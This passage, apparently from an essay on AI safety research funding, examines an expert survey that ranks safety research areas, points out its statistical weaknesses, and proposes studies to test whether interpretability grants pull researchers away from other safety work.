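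Interpretability areas are spread over much of the ranking. Testing and applying existing methods came 13th, just ahead of evaluation methods, while analysing features and circuits came 60th. So the specialists who answered favoured something close to the pragmatic work that Google DeepMind later adopted. The survey closed on 4 March 2025, before the company announced cuts to its research on sparse autoencoders, so the announcement could not have influenced their answers.

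The survey's ranking supports moving money from interpretability to only some other safety work. Defences against jailbreaks came 51st, and robustness to adversarial perturbations came 65th. A funder who followed the ranking would move money from circuit analysis to monitoring agents, but would also choose testing interpretability methods over either of those defences.

The survey's main weakness is its small number of raters. Only three people rated the importance of understanding language models' reasoning, and all gave it the maximum of 5. If one of them had given it a 4, the area would have fallen from 12th to 18th. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and one more point from one of them would have raised that area from 60th to 56th.

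Larger differences in rank can also be due to chance. Oversight of agents scored 0.29 points higher on importance than validating interpretability methods, but the reported variation between raters implies a standard error of about 0.35. Feature and circuit analysis had some of the widest disagreement in the survey, so some raters supported it strongly despite its low average.

Participants also rated the subjects they knew, and different people may have used the scale differently. If interpretability researchers are more modest about their field than evaluation researchers are about theirs, the ranking will favour evaluation. O'Brien and colleagues would need the same people to rate both fields to check this.

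The question about progress from an additional $10 million comes close to measuring marginal value, but the question about importance is about the effect of solving the whole problem. So multiplying the two scores doesn't give the amount of safety that $10 million would buy. The two-year limit also disadvantages long-term research. O'Brien and colleagues list mechanistic understanding of reasoning and elicitation of latent knowledge among the areas that probably need larger programmes lasting several years.

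The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which an international group of researchers published in 2025, divides technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them in use. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it describes research directions without ranking them, so it doesn't settle the question either.

### Studies that could detect displacement

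A better study would follow people whose funding changed for reasons unrelated to their plans. One opportunity is a grant call with more good applications than money. Researchers could compare interpretability applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and record what each person worked on over the next two years. The two groups should be similar apart from the grant, so the number of people displaced per grant would be

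share of rejected applicants doing other safety work − share of funded applicants doing other safety work

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of rejected applicants for interpretability grants move to evaluation, control or another area of safety, and that 10% of funded applicants do such work anyway. The difference is 30 percentage points, so every ten grants would take three researchers away from other safety work. If most rejected applicants instead take ordinary jobs in AI, the grants take very few researchers away from that work.

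The study would need about 32 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If the true figures were 20% and 10%, it would need about 200 per group. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call averaged less than $2 million for each of its 21 areas, so researchers would probably have to combine several calls or funders to get enough people.

This comparison covers only the applicants, but the money might also have gone to somebody else's project. Before each decision, funders could record which project they would support instead if they rejected the current one. Interpretability grants compete with testing for money if the alternative is usually a testing project, but not if the funder would usually keep the money or support another interpretability project. This would take a few minutes per grant, and funders could start with their next call for proposals.

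The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 provides a rougher test. Its charity, the FTX Future Fund, had given $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients that year, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, and then stopped abruptly for reasons unrelated to the research. Tracking any interpretability researchers who lost grants would show what they did without the money. But other areas of safety lost funding at the same time, leaving those researchers with fewer alternatives, so the result would probably understate how many would have switched in a normal year.

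Changes in companies' research priorities would be more informative if the companies shared their staff records. When Google DeepMind cut back research on sparse autoencoders, it could have recorded how many staff hours moved to monitoring, testing, or other kinds of interpretability. Researchers could then compare those changes with the same months at a laboratory that kept its priorities, as Riccaboni and Verginer compared medical research topics before and after the pandemic. They would need records from before the change, which only the companies have.
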